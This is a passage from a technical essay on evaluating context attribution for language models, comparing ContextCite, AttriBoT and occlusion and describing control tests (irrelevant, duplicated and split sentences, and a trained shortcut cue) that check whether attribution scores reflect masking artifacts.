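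The closest comparison in this study is between ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random coalitions, and AttriBoT. Trinh and colleagues calculate the geometric mean of the two measures of gain for the top one, two and three segments on three models. ContextCite was ahead in five of the nine settings, AttriBoT in three, and they tied in one. Some differences may be due to chance, because on LLaMA3-8B the gains for both methods are all multiples of one eighth, as they would be if the context had added only eight correct answers.

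AttriBoT is also an imperfect approximation of occlusion. On another dataset, TyDiQA, its Drop@1 for LLaMA3-8B was 38.94, compared with 64.23 for ContextCite. Exact leave-one-out could not score lower than ContextCite on this measure if both methods used the same segments and replies. Neither 2026 evaluation therefore supports choosing coalition methods over occlusion when both are tested under the same conditions.

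Fine-tuning changed the rankings substantially. Trinh and colleagues found agreement of 0.34 to 0.56 between the rankings before and after, where 1 means identical rankings and two random rankings of six segments would average about 0.33. They treat low agreement as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. But if attribution is meant to show which text the output depends on, the passage's credit should fall once the model can answer without it.

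### Controls an analyst can build

An analyst can build a test with a known answer from almost any prompt by adding whole sentences to it. The prompt is still ordinary text without an added sentence, so the analyst can measure that sentence's effect without masking, by comparing the model's outputs with and without it. The sentence's attribution should be close to the measured effect.

The simplest control is to insert an irrelevant sentence. Suppose the flight prompt has a score of 1.15, which rises to 1.20 when a sentence about the airport's café is added and falls to 0.70 when underscores replace that sentence. Occlusion credits the sentence with 0.50, but only 0.05 of that comes from adding the sentence. The other 0.45 comes from putting underscores in its place. The analyst should repeat this with the sentence at several positions, because the artifact may depend on position.

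A duplicated fact can be used to test whether a method accounts for redundancy. If the prompt states the price of Flight A in two separate sentences, deleting one loses no information. The score may still change a little, because repetition can add emphasis. Any further drop when underscores replace the sentence is an artifact. Models may rely more on a fact in one position than in the other, so the scores of the prompts without underscores are a better standard than the equal Shapley values that would result if the two sentences were interchangeable.

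A fact split across two sentences tests the opposite pattern. One sentence could be "The archive key is in Marit's locker" and the other "Marit's locker is number 62." The prompt then asks which locker contains the key. The facts should be invented so that the model can't have learned the answer in training. The prompt should also include other people's locker numbers, or the model could answer correctly by repeating the only number in the prompt. Suppose the scores are as follows.

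| How a sentence is removed | Neither present | First only | Second only | Both | Left-out effect of the first | Shapley value of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.45 |
| Replaced by underscores | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.85 |

The underscores add 0.1 to the left-out effect but 0.4 to the Shapley value, because they distort the score most when both sentences are missing. The Shapley value still divides the credit better, since two sentences that help only when both are present should share the total. So this control can reveal a masking artifact even in a method that handles the interaction correctly.

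The most demanding control is to train a model to use a known cue. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a version by Bastings and colleagues, who plant a shortcut in the data, check that the model uses it, and see whether the attribution ranks it near the top. For example, an analyst could add a rare word to training prompts whose correct answer is "A", then confirm that adding it to new prompts makes the model choose "A". The same word should receive little credit in the original model, which never learned the cue. If it receives a lot, the masking itself is a likely cause.

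A single strong cue is an easy test because its effect may be much larger than any artifact. The analyst can also fine-tune one model to respond only when two cues appear together (a complementary case) and another to respond to either cue (a redundant case), then compare occlusion with sampled Shapley values using the same replacement, score and number of model calls. This requires a model that can be fine-tuned, and the results may not carry over to a different model.
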